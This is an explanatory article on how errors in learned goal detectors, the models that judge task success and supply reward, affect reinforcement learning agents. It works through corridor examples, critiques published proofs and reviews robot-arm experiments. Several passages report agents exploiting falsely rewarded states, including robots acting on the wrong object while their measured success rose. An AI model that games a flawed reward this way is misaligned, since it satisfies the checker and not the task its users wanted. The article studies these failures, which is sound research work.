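# False positives and false negatives in learned goal detectors: which error harms a reinforcement learning agent more, and when

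## What is a learned goal detector, and what two errors can it make?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to repeat the behaviour that brought more reward. An agent that follows instructions needs a reward that depends on whether it has carried them out, but in many settings nobody can write a rule that checks this. Engineers then train a second model, called a learned goal detector, to judge from camera images or other observations whether the agent has achieved the goal, and they use its judgment as the reward.

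The detector can err in two ways. It can signal success when the agent has not achieved the goal, which is a false positive, or fail to signal success when the agent has achieved it, which is a false negative. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives harmed learning more than false negatives did.

### One agent and one instruction

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) presents a simulated grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, doors and keys, and a small artificial language for giving an agent instructions such as "pick up the red key". The state is the complete description of this world at one moment, including where every object lies, which doors are locked and what the agent is carrying. The agent's observation covers only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. At each step the agent takes one action,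 such as turning, moving forward or picking up the object ahead. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each one. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that attempt.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for picking up the red key and 0 at every other step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

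return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on basic concepts, gives two reasons for discounting: a reward now is better than the same reward later, and an undiscounted sum of rewards over infinitely many steps may not converge.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. For an agent on the shortest route, a state k steps from the red key has value γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the value is about 0.9 at ten steps and 0.6 at fifty. Many algorithms estimate values with the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected reward there plus γ times the value of the next state. High value therefore spreads backwards from beside the key to the cells that lead there, and it spreads the same way from any other place where the detector gives a reward.

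A sparse reward is given only at the goal. It is hard to learn from because an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal and gets no reward until it does. Huang and colleagues model this early phase of learning as a random walk through the possible settings of the policy network, in which the expected number of steps grows with the square of the distance to a working policy. Splitting a long task into instructions that each carry a reward shortens the walk, and ten equal stages can cut the expected time to a tenth. The argument assumes that the stages lie roughly on the way to the goal and that the extra rewards are correct. A dense reward is given at every step, according to estimated progress.

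### Why a model has to judge success

BabyAI doesn't require a learned detector because it includes a verifier, which is code that checks whether the agent's actions have fulfilled the instruction. For example, the agent fulfills "go to a red door" by reaching any red door in the grid. Experimenters can also use a simulator's true state to build a simulated detector, which computes whether the goal has been reached and then adds errors at a rate they choose.

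Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *ROBOMETER* that state information is often unavailable or hard to obtain once a robot leaves the simulator. The detector then has to rely mostly on camera images. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) distinguish the difficulty of recognising the arrangement of objects from pixels from that of deciding what counts as success when the goal is vague or subjective. Even in a simulator, with every state variable available, a goal such as building a house is difficult to express in code, as Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*.

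### Forms of detector

The most direct form of learned goal detector is a classifier trained on labelled images of the task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to train one for a robot arm. An operator steers the arm through the task and clicks a button when it succeeds. Images from those moments get the label 1, and all others get the label 0. A small network on top of a pre-trained image model then learns to predict the label in 100 training iterations. For some tasks, the operators recorded additional false positive and false negative samples to improve the classifier. Such a detector is built for one task under the conditions of its training images, and Du and colleagues observe that a new task or a changed scene typically requires new labels.

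A similarity score does without task labels. CLIP and related models, trained on images paired with text, turn an image and a sentence each into a list of numbers, an embedding, in such a way that matching pairs point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between the two embeddings measures the match:

similarity = E(l) · E(x) / (‖E(l)‖ ‖E(x)‖)

Here E(l) is the embedding of the instruction and E(x) is that of the image or video. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this number directly as the reward. Huang and colleagues test one model that takes the current video frame as input and another that compares the instruction with changes along the agent's trajectory.

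Similarity is a matter of degree, whereas a verdict is yes or no. Baumli and colleagues get from one to the other by making instructions compete. They take the similarity s(l) between the current image and the instruction l, along with the similarities for other instructions that are possible in the same environment, and compute

p(l) = exp(s(l)/T) / Σ exp(s(l′)/T)

where the sum runs over all the instructions in the set and the temperature T sets how sharply the best match stands out. The reward is 1 if p(l) exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. With "pick up the blue key" in the set, an image has to match the red key clearly better than the blue one before it earns anything.

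A third form of detector asks a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, whether the agent succeeded. Du and colleagues ask questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" about clips of eight frames. They first fine-tuned their model, a three-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Flamingo, on clips labelled by human raters. Later systems can skip the fine-tuning. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the initial image, a generated image of the completed task and one frame from the attempt, and ask for a 1 or a 0. They do this only for episodes in which some frame closely resembles the generated image, and they use the closest frame, which helps to avoid views where the robot's arm hides the object. All other episodes get a success reward of zero without being shown to GPT-5.5,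 so any real success among them becomes a false negative.

A detector can also combine these forms. Liang and colleagues add trained outputs to a vision-language model. For every frame, the outputs estimate progress and whether the task is complete.

### Counting the errors

Every judgement falls into one of four cells:

| | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Detector signals success | true positive | false positive |
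| Detector does not signal | false negative | true negative |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true failures that the detector rewards. The false negative rate is the share of true successes that it misses. Recall is the share of true successes that it signals, so recall and the false negative rate add up to 1. Precision is the share of signalled successes that are real. It depends on something outside the detector, the base rate b, which is the share of the judged states or episodes that are true successes:

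precision = recall × b / (recall × b + FPR × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are successes and trigger a signal, and the denominator adds the share that are failures and trigger one anyway. When successes are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false signals than true ones, because it applies to so many failures. With a recall of 0.9, a false positive rate of 0.01 and one success in a thousand cases, only about 8% of the signals are real. An agent at the start of training is in roughly this position. As it improves, b rises, and precision rises too if the two error rates stay constant. They may not, because a changing policy also changes which failures the detector has to classify.

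Common summary scores can hide this. Du and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, because their test sets may contain far more of one than the other. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but the detector in the example above would score 94.5%. Baumli and colleagues plot precision against recall on a fixed collection of recorded trajectories, varying the threshold β to trace the curve. A higher threshold generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives. The precision on such a curve depends on the collection's base rate of success, which will usually be higher than the base rate in a beginner agent's episodes.

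A detector's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per frame, per clip or per episode. In their simulated household, Du and colleagues count a whole episode as successful if the model classifies any clip in it as a success, so each extra clip adds another chance of a false positive. If a detector judged every frame and erred independently on 1% of them, about 63% of failed 100-frame episodes would contain at least one false positive.

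Authors also differ on what counts as a false positive. Huang and colleagues include any reward above zero for an unfulfilled instruction, so with a graded similarity score, even small rewards for near misses count. The labels used to identify errors can also be unreliable. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, train a success classifier from moments when a human operator confirmed success. They caution that a missing confirmation does not prove failure, because the operator may have been late or forgotten. They therefore report their measurements as agreement with the confirmations, not as accuracy on the task itself.

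Error rates also don't measure whether an error repeats. A random error occurs by chance on each judgement, independent of the state, while a fixed error recurs whenever the agent returns to the same state or behaviour. Learned detectors often make fixed errors, because a network without any randomness always gives the same image the same score. Baumli and colleagues keep the set of competing instructions constant throughout training so that rewards don't vary by chance. A fixed false positive that the agent can learn to trigger at will is a reliably reachable false positive. For example, a detector that mistakes an orange key for a red one makes this kind of error in any room where the agent can reach an orange key.

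### What the verdict controls

Every goal detector gives reward, and some do only that. Liu and colleagues, for example, consult GPT-5.5 only after each episode has run to its end. In the experiments of Baumli and colleagues, a positive verdict also ends the episode immediately, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. In Zhang and colleagues' work on physical robot arms, either a human confirmation or a run of consecutive frames above the classifier's threshold triggers the reward and ends the attempt.

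When the agent has a list of instructions, the detector may also move it to the next one. An instruction pointer records which instruction is current. Huang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement with similarity scores, in which the rewards for an instruction accumulate until they reach a cap, for example 2.0, and the pointer then advances. Enough small scores can reach the cap, so the pointer can advance without any single moment of success. Liang and colleagues use one model to supply the reward, end episodes and, in a two-stage task, switch the robot to the second stage, so a person has to step in only to put the objects back.

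### Bonuses, algorithms and relabelling

Because success rewards are sparse, many agents also receive an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to predict the output of another whose random weights stay fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for observations unlike those in past training. DEIR, the method that Huang and colleagues use for comparison, also rewards novel observations. Neither bonus depends on the instruction or the detector, so both continue to reward exploration when the detector is wrong.

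Experiments on detector errors often use two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of episodes with the current policy and makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It limits how far the policy can shift in one round of updates, then discards the batch. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) suits robots because it handles continuous actions, such as joint movements. It stores past steps with their rewards in a replay buffer, learns from them to estimate the value of each action in each state, and shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. A stored step can be used in many updates, even if it was wrongly rewarded.

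A replay buffer also allows goal relabelling, in which the algorithm stores an attempt as if the outcome it reached had been its goal. For example, if an arm was supposed to push a block to the left edge of a table but pushed it to the right edge, the attempt can be stored as a successful push to the right edge. This gives the agent more successes to learn from, which helps greatly when real ones are rare. The relabelling is exact when the block positions are known. When only images and written instructions are available, a model has to identify which instruction the attempt fulfilled, and Baumli and colleagues cite earlier systems that used vision-language models for this. A false positive at that point enters the training data as a success.

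## Why would a false reward mislead an agent more than a missing one?

A false positive rewards the agent in the wrong place, so it can learn to go there. A false negative removes some of the reward from the right place, but as long as the detector still signals some successes, the right place remains the only one where the agent is rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) makes an early form of this argument, concluding that a false positive can significantly hurt what the agent learns, while false negatives are "much more tolerable".

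The agent has no separate measure of how much reward a success should bring, so it can only compare the returns of the behaviours it has tried. Suppose the detector judges each episode once, rewards each true success with probability q, and never rewards a failure. Every policy's expected return is then q times what it would be under a perfect detector, so the best policy is still the best. Learning takes longer because fewer successful episodes are rewarded, and at q = 0 the agent has nothing to learn from.

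A false positive adds a new option to the comparison. Whether that option wins depends on how much it pays, how far away it is, and whether the agent can collect it more than once. (Random errors, which favour no particular place, work differently.)

### A corridor with two rewards

In this example, an agent in a corridor can step left, step right or stay where it is, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The true goal is ten steps to the right of the start. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so its value from the start is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. The detector misclassifies a cell two steps to the left of the start as the goal. A reward of x in that cell has a value of 0.9² × x, or 0.81x, from the start.

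Suppose first that any reward ends the episode, so the agent can collect only one of the two. It will prefer the false positive when 0.81x exceeds 0.349, that is, when x is above 0.43. A detector that gave this cell a score of 0.5 would therefore lead the agent to the false positive, even though the reward at the true goal is twice as large.

Now suppose the episode continues after a false positive, and the detector gives a reward of 0.1 on every step that the agent stays in the cell. On arrival, these rewards are worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1, which is 0.81 from the start. Each is a tenth of the true reward, but together they are worth more than twice as much as the goal. The best policy under this detector is to walk two steps left and stay there forever.

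The result changes if the detector gives the 0.1 reward only once. The agent can then collect it and still walk to the goal, arriving after 14 steps instead of ten. The false positive contributes 0.081 and the delayed goal 0.9¹⁴, or 0.229, for a total of 0.310. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.349, so the best policy ignores the false positive, which can harm the agent only by interfering with learning. Such harm is plausible because an agent that steps left or right at random reaches the false positive before the goal five times out of six, and the order in which it finds rewards can affect what it learns.

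At γ = 0.9, a one-off false reward has to exceed 0.148 to make the detour worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, later rewards are discounted less and the threshold is only 0.036, so the best policy does collect the false reward of 0.1. This does little damage, because the agent then turns round and reaches the goal four steps late, which lowers its true return from 0.904 to 0.869. In this example, whether the agent can repeat the reward matters far more than the reward's size.

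Missed successes do much less in the same corridor. Let the detector miss half of them at random, and let the agent wait at the goal for another judgement if the first one fails. Its expected return v on arrival satisfies

v = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × v

which gives v = 0.909. From the start, the goal is therefore worth 0.317 instead of 0.349. Even a detector that missed nine successes in ten would leave it worth 0.184. If the agent gets only one judgement per episode, missing half the successes halves the value to 0.174. In all of these cases nothing else in the corridor pays, so walking right is still the best policy. This holds only for random misses. If the detector never recognises success at this goal, waiting doesn't help and the value is zero.

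The two errors can also combine. If the detector judges each episode once and misses half the successes, a false positive that ends the episode needs a reward of only 0.22 for the agent to prefer it, compared with 0.43 if it missed none. False negatives that would be harmless if nothing else were rewarded can therefore lead the agent to choose a false positive.

### A first proof, later withdrawn

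The corridor shows that false positives can be worse, but it is one example with convenient numbers. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) tried to prove more generally that false positives slow learning even when they are smaller than the true rewards. They considered trajectories that match an instruction only in part, such as by performing the right action on the wrong object, and still earn a reduced reward.

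Their proof concerns actor-critic algorithms, which, like DDPG, shift the policy towards actions with a high Q(s,a), the estimated return after taking action a in state s. Huang and colleagues divide policies into acceptable ones, which reach a goal state, and suboptimal ones, which match the instruction in part and collect false positives. They then write the update to the policy as

c · R_false · ∇π(a|s) + (R_true − R_false) · P · ∇π(a|s)

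R_true is the average return of acceptable policies, R_false is the average return of partly matching policies, P is the probability that the policy is acceptable, and c is a constant. ∇π(a|s) is the change in the network's weights that most increases the probability of action a. Huang and colleagues interpret R_true − R_false as the rate at which the agent approaches acceptable policies, and the part containing c as a deviation from that direction. On this interpretation, more reward for partial matches slows progress and increases the deviation.

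They add that learning should still converge in theory, because the false rewards are smaller than the true ones. But in the corridor, a reward of 0.1 on every step adds up to a larger return than a single reward of 1, and the agent maximises return. The claim therefore holds only if partly matching behaviour earns less over a whole episode than completing the task, a condition that Huang and colleagues did build into their simulated detectors.

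Huang and colleagues reprinted a version of this proof in an appendix to their later paper, with a warning that it was deprecated because a reviewer had found it problematic. They kept it only for reference and did not say what was wrong with it.

The algebra has at least one fault. Both parts multiply the same vector, ∇π(a|s), so neither can be a deviation from the other's direction. The derivation splits the average return over all trajectories into two parts. Adding them restores that average, which rises when false positives earn more reward. Taken literally, the formula implies that false positives make the update larger. It also uses one average for every action, whereas a policy update depends on how the estimates differ between actions.

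### Treating the detector's reward as a guess about value

Huang and colleagues replaced this proof with one that relies on a framework from Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. A heuristic h(s) is a guess at V*(s), the value of state s under the best possible policy. Cheng and colleagues pay this guess to the agent as extra reward and, in exchange, make the agent look less far ahead. They replace the reward r and the discount γ with

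r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1 − λ)γ · E[h(s′)]  and  γ̃ = λγ

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the heuristic vanishes and the agent faces the original problem. At λ = 0 it looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. If the heuristic equals V*, one step is enough, because V* already takes the future into account. Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training, so that an imperfect guess guides the early search and then fades out.

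The heuristic-guided method differs from potential-based reward shaping, an older method that adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward and leaves the discount unchanged. The subtraction cancels whatever the agent gains from h. Suppose γ is 0.9 and h is 0.1 in the corridor's misjudged cell and zero elsewhere. The agent gains 0.09 for stepping into the cell, loses 0.01 for each further step there, and loses 0.1 for leaving. After discounting, the total is zero whether the agent leaves at once or stays forever. No choice of h can change which policy is best under potential-based shaping. Adding a detector's score directly to the reward involves no such subtraction, and neither does the heuristic-guided method, so in both cases an error can change the best policy.

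Cheng and colleagues measure the resulting damage by the performance gap, which is the value of the best policy from the start minus the value of the policy the agent has actually learned. They prove that

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias

Here s₀ is the starting state and V^π is the value under the agent's policy π. Regret measures how far the agent is from the best policy for the altered problem, and is zero once the agent has solved that problem. Bias is the value lost by solving the altered problem instead of the original one. Regret depends mainly on the learning algorithm, and bias depends on the quality of the heuristic. If h equals V*, the bias is zero for every λ.

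For other heuristics they derive an upper limit on the bias:

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ · (U + O)

U = E_best [ Σ (λγ)ᵗ⁻¹ · (V*(sₜ) − h(sₜ)) ]

O = E_agent [ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · (h(sₜ) − Ṽ*(sₜ)) ]

U and O are both sums over time steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. U adds up how far the heuristic h underestimates V* along the best policy's path. O adds up how far h exceeds Ṽ*, the best achievable value in the altered problem, along the agent's own path. Raising h everywhere lowers U and raises O, so we can't tell from the formula alone which kind of error is worse.

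### The argument from pessimism

Huang and colleagues treat a detector's reward as a heuristic. An agent that has followed its instructions well so far is presumably closer to the final goal, so a high score is in effect a high estimate of future reward. A false positive makes the agent appear closer to the goal than it is, because the agent will have to go back and carry out the instruction properly. They conclude that a false positive makes the heuristic h(s) overestimate the state's true value V*(s), so that h(s) > V*(s). They define a false negative as an estimate near zero in a state whose true value is higher.

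The next step uses a property that Cheng and colleagues call improvable and Huang and colleagues call pessimistic. A heuristic has it if, in every state s,

maxₐ ( r(s,a) + γ · E[h(s′)] ) ≥ h(s)

In words, the immediate reward for some action plus the heuristic's discounted guess for the next state must be at least as high as its guess for the current state. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a heuristic never exceeds Ṽ*, so O is at most zero and U alone limits the bias.

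One overestimate is enough to break the property. Suppose that h(s), the guess for state s, is above V*(s), while the guesses for all the states the agent can reach next are at or below their true values. Looking one step ahead from s then gives at most V*(s), which is less than h(s), so the condition fails there. Huang and colleagues argue that O can then grow through feedback. The agent moves toward falsely high states, strays further from the best path, and encounters more falsely high states along the way. They say that the bias then has no closed-form upper bound, meaning no fixed formula that limits it in advance. They conclude that false negatives preserve the limit on bias, while false positives increase the bias and may slow convergence.

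The advice to prefer low guesses contrasts with classical planning, where, as Cheng and colleagues point out, algorithms traditionally want heuristics that never underestimate the achievable return. A search algorithm uses its guess only to decide where to look next, and looking there can correct a guess that is too high. In the heuristic-guided method, the agent receives the guess as reward, so going there seems to confirm it. A detector's false positive has the same effect, and this is the most persuasive part of the feedback argument.

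### Problems with the second proof

The proof doesn't establish that false positives do more harm, partly because a false negative can also break the pessimism condition. This happens in the corridor without the misjudged cell if the heuristic equals V* everywhere except in the cell just right of the start, where the true value is 0.387 and the heuristic is zero. The heuristic doesn't overestimate any state, but the condition fails at the start, where the heuristic is 0.349 and the best one-step look-ahead, which comes from staying put, is 0.314. Huang and colleagues describe the condition as essentially meaning that the heuristic never overestimates, but it is stricter than that. The heuristic at each state also can't exceed the best one-step look-ahead, which depends on the heuristic's values at neighbouring states.

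A missed cell can be as harmful as an overestimate. At λ = 0.5, the missed cell makes walking to the goal worth 0.174 in the altered problem, while staying at the start forever is worth 0.285. The agent therefore never moves and loses the full 0.349. According to the proof, a heuristic without overestimates should have a bias of at most (1 − λ)γU, which is 0.174 here, but the actual bias is twice that.

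If we correct the missed cell and put a false positive in the cell just left of the start, with a heuristic of 1, the agent steps left, stays there and also loses 0.349. At λ = 0.95, it would walk to the goal despite either error.

False negatives are especially harmful in a corridor because the agent can't walk round the missed cell. In an open room it could walk round that cell, but a falsely rewarded cell would still attract it from every side. This is a good reason to expect false positives to do more damage in many environments, though the argument depends on the layout of the states and isn't part of the proof.

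An overestimate can also be harmless. Cheng and colleagues show that adding the same constant to the heuristic in every state changes neither regret nor bias. The heuristic V* + 5 overestimates every state and violates the pessimism condition everywhere, but its bias is zero because U falls by exactly as much as O rises in the bound. A heuristic misleads the agent when overestimates or underestimates make the wrong states look better than the right ones.

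Cheng and colleagues give an example of a heuristic that misleads an agent without overestimating the value of any state. Their agent starts in the third of ten cells in a row, with γ = 0.9, and the best policy always moves right. They try two heuristics at λ = 0.5. The agent finds the best policy when the heuristic is each cell's value under random movement, because these values are low but rise and fall in the same places as V*. It fails when the heuristic is each cell's value under a short-sighted policy. Both heuristics are the values of real policies, so neither overestimates any state, and both satisfy the pessimism condition.

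The link between false rewards and overestimates is also weak. The misjudged cell in the corridor has a true value of 0.9¹², or 0.282, because the agent can still walk from there to the goal. If the detector's reward of 0.1 serves as the heuristic there, it is an underestimate, even though the reward is a false positive. An appendix by Huang and colleagues weakens the link further, because it defines the heuristic as V* multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so the heuristic can never exceed V*. The factor is built from a product of the detector's past rewards, so a single missed success, which gives a reward of zero, reduces the factor to zero for the rest of the trajectory.

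The final step compares upper limits, which are poor evidence of actual harm. If the heuristic is zero throughout the corridor and λ = 0.5, the limit from U is 0.348, almost everything the agent could earn. But an agent that solves the altered problem actually loses nothing, because the goal is still the only reward and the best policy is still to walk right. We therefore can't tell which error harms the agent more from a loose limit on one and no limit on the other.

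Nor is a limit really missing. Cheng and colleagues provide one that covers overestimates and underestimates alike. If, after adding some constant, the heuristic is within ε of V* in every state, then

bias ≤ (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)² · ε

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the bound is about 30ε. This guarantee is very weak, and both papers note that the error is hard to bound in every state when there are many. But the bound has a closed form and is the same for errors in either direction.

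An even simpler limit applies in the setting that Huang and colleagues analyse, where the only environmental reward is a single 1 at the goal. The best policy's value is at most 1 and any other policy's value is at least 0, so the performance gap cannot exceed 1. Since regret is never negative, bias cannot exceed 1 either. Feedback from false positives may raise the loss to that limit, but not beyond it.

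The framework also fits the training procedure only loosely. The theorem covers an agent that uses the shortened discount λγ. Huang and colleagues' published procedure adds the detector's reward to the environment's reward but keeps the full γ when it updates the value estimates. This procedure is closer to the plain corridor, where the agent adds up false and true rewards over the same long horizon.

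Finally, the proof covers only bias. Huang and colleagues leave regret to the learning algorithm and argue that a smaller bound on the gap implies faster convergence. But bias concerns which policy is best under the heuristic's altered rewards, while regret depends on how long the agent takes to find that policy. In the corridor, the one-off reward of 0.1 leaves the best policy unchanged at γ = 0.9. All of its harm would come from the agent spending part of its training on the wrong side of the start, which an analysis of bias alone cannot measure.

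## What happened when each error was injected into a goal-reaching robot?

Lin, Baweja and Held tested the two errors separately in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, a 2019 workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University. A goal could be a point for a robot's hand to reach or an image of how the scene should look.

### Flipping the verdicts

In the test, a simulated arm had to move its hand to a given position in three dimensions. Lin and colleagues used a simulated detector that determined success from the hand's true distance to the target, and they corrupted its outputs in two ways. In some runs they relabeled true failures as successes with a set probability, and in others they relabeled true successes as failures.

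The arm learned with DDPG and goal relabelling. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the relabelling method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* and used it to teach a robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects with only a yes-or-no reward. Relabelling was crucial to making training possible in their experiments.

The arm still learned when the false negative rate was very high, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose. The harm from false positives is surprising because the errors were random, so they gave the agent no particular false goal to return to. An untrained arm fails far more often than it succeeds, so at equal rates it receives far more false positives than false negatives.

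Lin and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, with a different random seed each time. Two runs are enough to show a large difference, such as one method learning a task and another failing, but not to reliably rank methods that perform about equally well.

### A reward for exact matches only

If false positives are costly and false negatives are cheap, an engineer should accept a great many false negatives to get rid of false positives. Lin and colleagues took this to its limit with what they call an indicator reward:

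r(o′, g) = +1 if o′ = g, and −1 otherwise

Here o′ is the observation after the agent's action and g is the goal observation. For a robot with a camera, both are images, and every pixel has to match. This reward gives a false positive only if two different situations produce the same image, as could happen if the arm hid the object. It gives very many false negatives. A hand one millimetre from the target has succeeded for practical purposes but still gets −1, and camera noise alone can make two pictures of the same scene differ.

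An agent that only tried to match the goals it was given would therefore almost never receive a positive reward. Goal relabelling fixes this by replacing a step's goal with the image that the step led to. The observation and the goal are then the same image, so the reward is +1 and no model is needed to check whether they match. Because the network receives the goal image as an input, it can learn from many such steps which actions lead to which images, and apply this to goals it has never reached.

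### Balancing and filtering

Relabelling doesn't always produce a success. In the plain version of the method, the algorithm replaces the goal 90% of the time with a random later observation from the same episode. The step gets +1 only if that observation is the next one. If all later observations are equally likely to be chosen, about 8% of the training steps from a 50-step episode get a positive reward this way.

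Reward balancing fixes the proportions instead. For every step it takes from the replay buffer, the algorithm picks one of three goals:

| Goal attached to the step | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The observation that the step led to | 45% | +1, correct by construction |
| A later observation from the same episode | 45% | −1, sometimes a false negative |
| The original goal | 10% | −1, sometimes a false negative |

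When the arm hardly moves between two observations, the later one produces a false negative. The two images show nearly the same position, which should count as a success, but they differ in a few pixels. This may become more common as the arm improves, because an arm that has reached its target tends to stay there.

Reward filtering removes some of these errors. It relies on the Q-function, the network's estimate of the return after a given action. If the arm needs k more steps to reach the goal and then stays there, it receives −1 for k steps and +1 forever after, so

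Q = −(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + … = (2γᵏ − 1) / (1 − γ)

Lin and colleagues set γ to (T − 1)/T, where T is the length of an episode, so γ is 0.98 for a 50-step episode. Q is then 50 when the action reaches the goal at once, 48 when the arm needs one more step and about 32 when it needs ten more. The filter's threshold is 49, halfway between the first two values. If a step has a reward of −1 but the network estimates its Q above 49, the algorithm treats the reward as a false negative and discards the step.

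The filter uses the Q estimates it helps train, so if the network wrongly gives a step a very high Q, the filter discards the negative reward that would have corrected it. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by choosing a conservative threshold and starting the network with low estimates. Discarding a step is also safer than changing its reward to +1, because a wrong discard removes a correct label but never adds a false positive.

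### How much time an exact match can cost

Q falls as k rises, so an agent that maximises Q reaches the exact goal observation as quickly as possible. This is stricter than the real task, which accepts any observation that is close enough. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the time the agent can lose by aiming for the exact goal:

1. Let t₁ be the fewest steps in which the agent can reach any acceptable observation, and t₂ the fewest in which it can reach the exact goal.
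2. Let d be the diameter of the acceptable set, which is the largest number of steps that the agent can need to get from one acceptable observation to another.
3. The agent could go to the nearest acceptable observation and from there to the exact goal, so t₂ ≤ t₁ + d.
4. The exact goal is itself acceptable. An agent that heads for it therefore enters the acceptable set after some number of steps t₃ ≤ t₂.
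5. Compared with the best possible policy, the agent takes at most t₃/t₁ ≤ (t₁ + d)/t₁ times as long.

In their experiment on a real arm, the hand could move five centimetres per step in each direction, and a position within ten centimetres of the target counted as a success. Opposite edges of the acceptable region are 20 centimetres apart, so d is about four steps. If the nearest edge is 12 steps away, the agent takes at most 16/12, or about 1.33, times as long as necessary. The actual loss is usually smaller, because a hand moving straight towards the centre of the region crosses the edge on the way.

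The diameter is much larger when the task leaves most of the scene unspecified. If a robot has to put a cube in a certain place, the arm may end up anywhere, but an exact match also requires the arm to match its pose in the goal image. *OGBench* (2024), a later benchmark, has the same problem because it uses the simulator's complete state as the goal. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) measured the effect on *OGBench*'s manipulation tasks with five learning algorithms. The robots succeeded 24.5% of the time on average when the relabelled goals specified the full state, and 60.6% when the goals specified only the variables that the task depends on. In a simple maze where the full state contains little besides the agent's position, the rates were almost identical, at 47.2% and 47.6%.

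The bound also assumes that the agent can reach the exact goal. In a continuous space, any randomness in the movement makes the probability of an exact match zero. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, point out that if an exact match earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the true Q-function is then zero for every action and cannot guide the agent. Relabelling produces estimates above zero only because it chooses the goal after the agent has arrived. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that these estimates can't be the expected return, and that it is unclear what the agent is optimising. The method still works, probably because neural networks give similar outputs for similar images, which spreads the credit for an exact match to near misses. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops more principled algorithms for infinitely sparse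 rewards, but tests them only in toy environments.

Randomness can bring back a kind of false positive. *How Far I'll Go* (2022) added random noise to the actions of a simulated arm and trained several methods on the recordings. If noise pushes the hand to some position, relabelling stores that position as the goal and credits the chosen action with reaching it. The observation does match the goal, but the same action may not lead there again. All the methods that used relabelling performed worse even at the lowest noise level, while a method without relabelling was unaffected.

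### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Lin and colleagues tested the complete method on three simulated tasks, using colour and depth images. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves to a point in a plane. In FetchReach, a robot's hand moves to a point in three dimensions. In RopePush, a robot has three pushes to bring a rope of 15 links into a target shape. An image-based reward is useful for tasks like RopePush because a rope's shape is hard to measure outside a simulator.

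The exact-match agent performed almost as well on all three tasks as an "oracle" agent trained with correct rewards from the simulator's state, which the exact-match agent did not have. Other agents were trained with one of three learned rewards that compare images through embeddings. One of these rewarded the agent according to the cosine similarity between an autoencoder's embeddings of the current image and the goal image. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. On RopePush, only the oracle and the exact-match agent learned to place the rope with reasonable accuracy.

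Lin and colleagues attribute this to agents with learned rewards exploiting states that scored highly although the goal had not been achieved. This is plausible, and *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar case in which training on a learned visual reward made robots act on the wrong object more often even as their success rate rose. But the 2019 comparison doesn't isolate false positives as the injection test does, because its learned rewards were also graded, whereas the exact-match reward is all or nothing.

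With the exact-match reward, the agent performed best on Reacher and FetchReach only with balancing, and it didn't learn on RopePush without filtering. Episode length probably explains part of this difference. RopePush episodes have only three steps, so plain relabelling already chooses the next observation as the goal for about 55% of the training steps, and there is no shortage of successes for balancing to correct.

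The exact-match reward had one unexpected advantage in a version of FetchReach where the agents received the simulator's state as input. The oracle agent stopped improving once its hand was within five centimetres of the target, because that earned the full reward, but the exact-match agent kept moving closer. If the tolerance is too generous for the user's purpose, the agent has no reason to be more precise, even if the detector makes no errors.

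The last experiment used a real Sawyer robot arm with a depth camera. Each goal was an image of the arm at a random position in a box with a 1.3-metre diagonal, and the arm had 25 steps to get there. With balancing and filtering, it ended about as close to its targets as an arm trained with correct rewards. Without them, it did significantly worse, and its training eventually diverged, so the arm got further from its goals. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the large number of negative rewards, many of which were false negatives.

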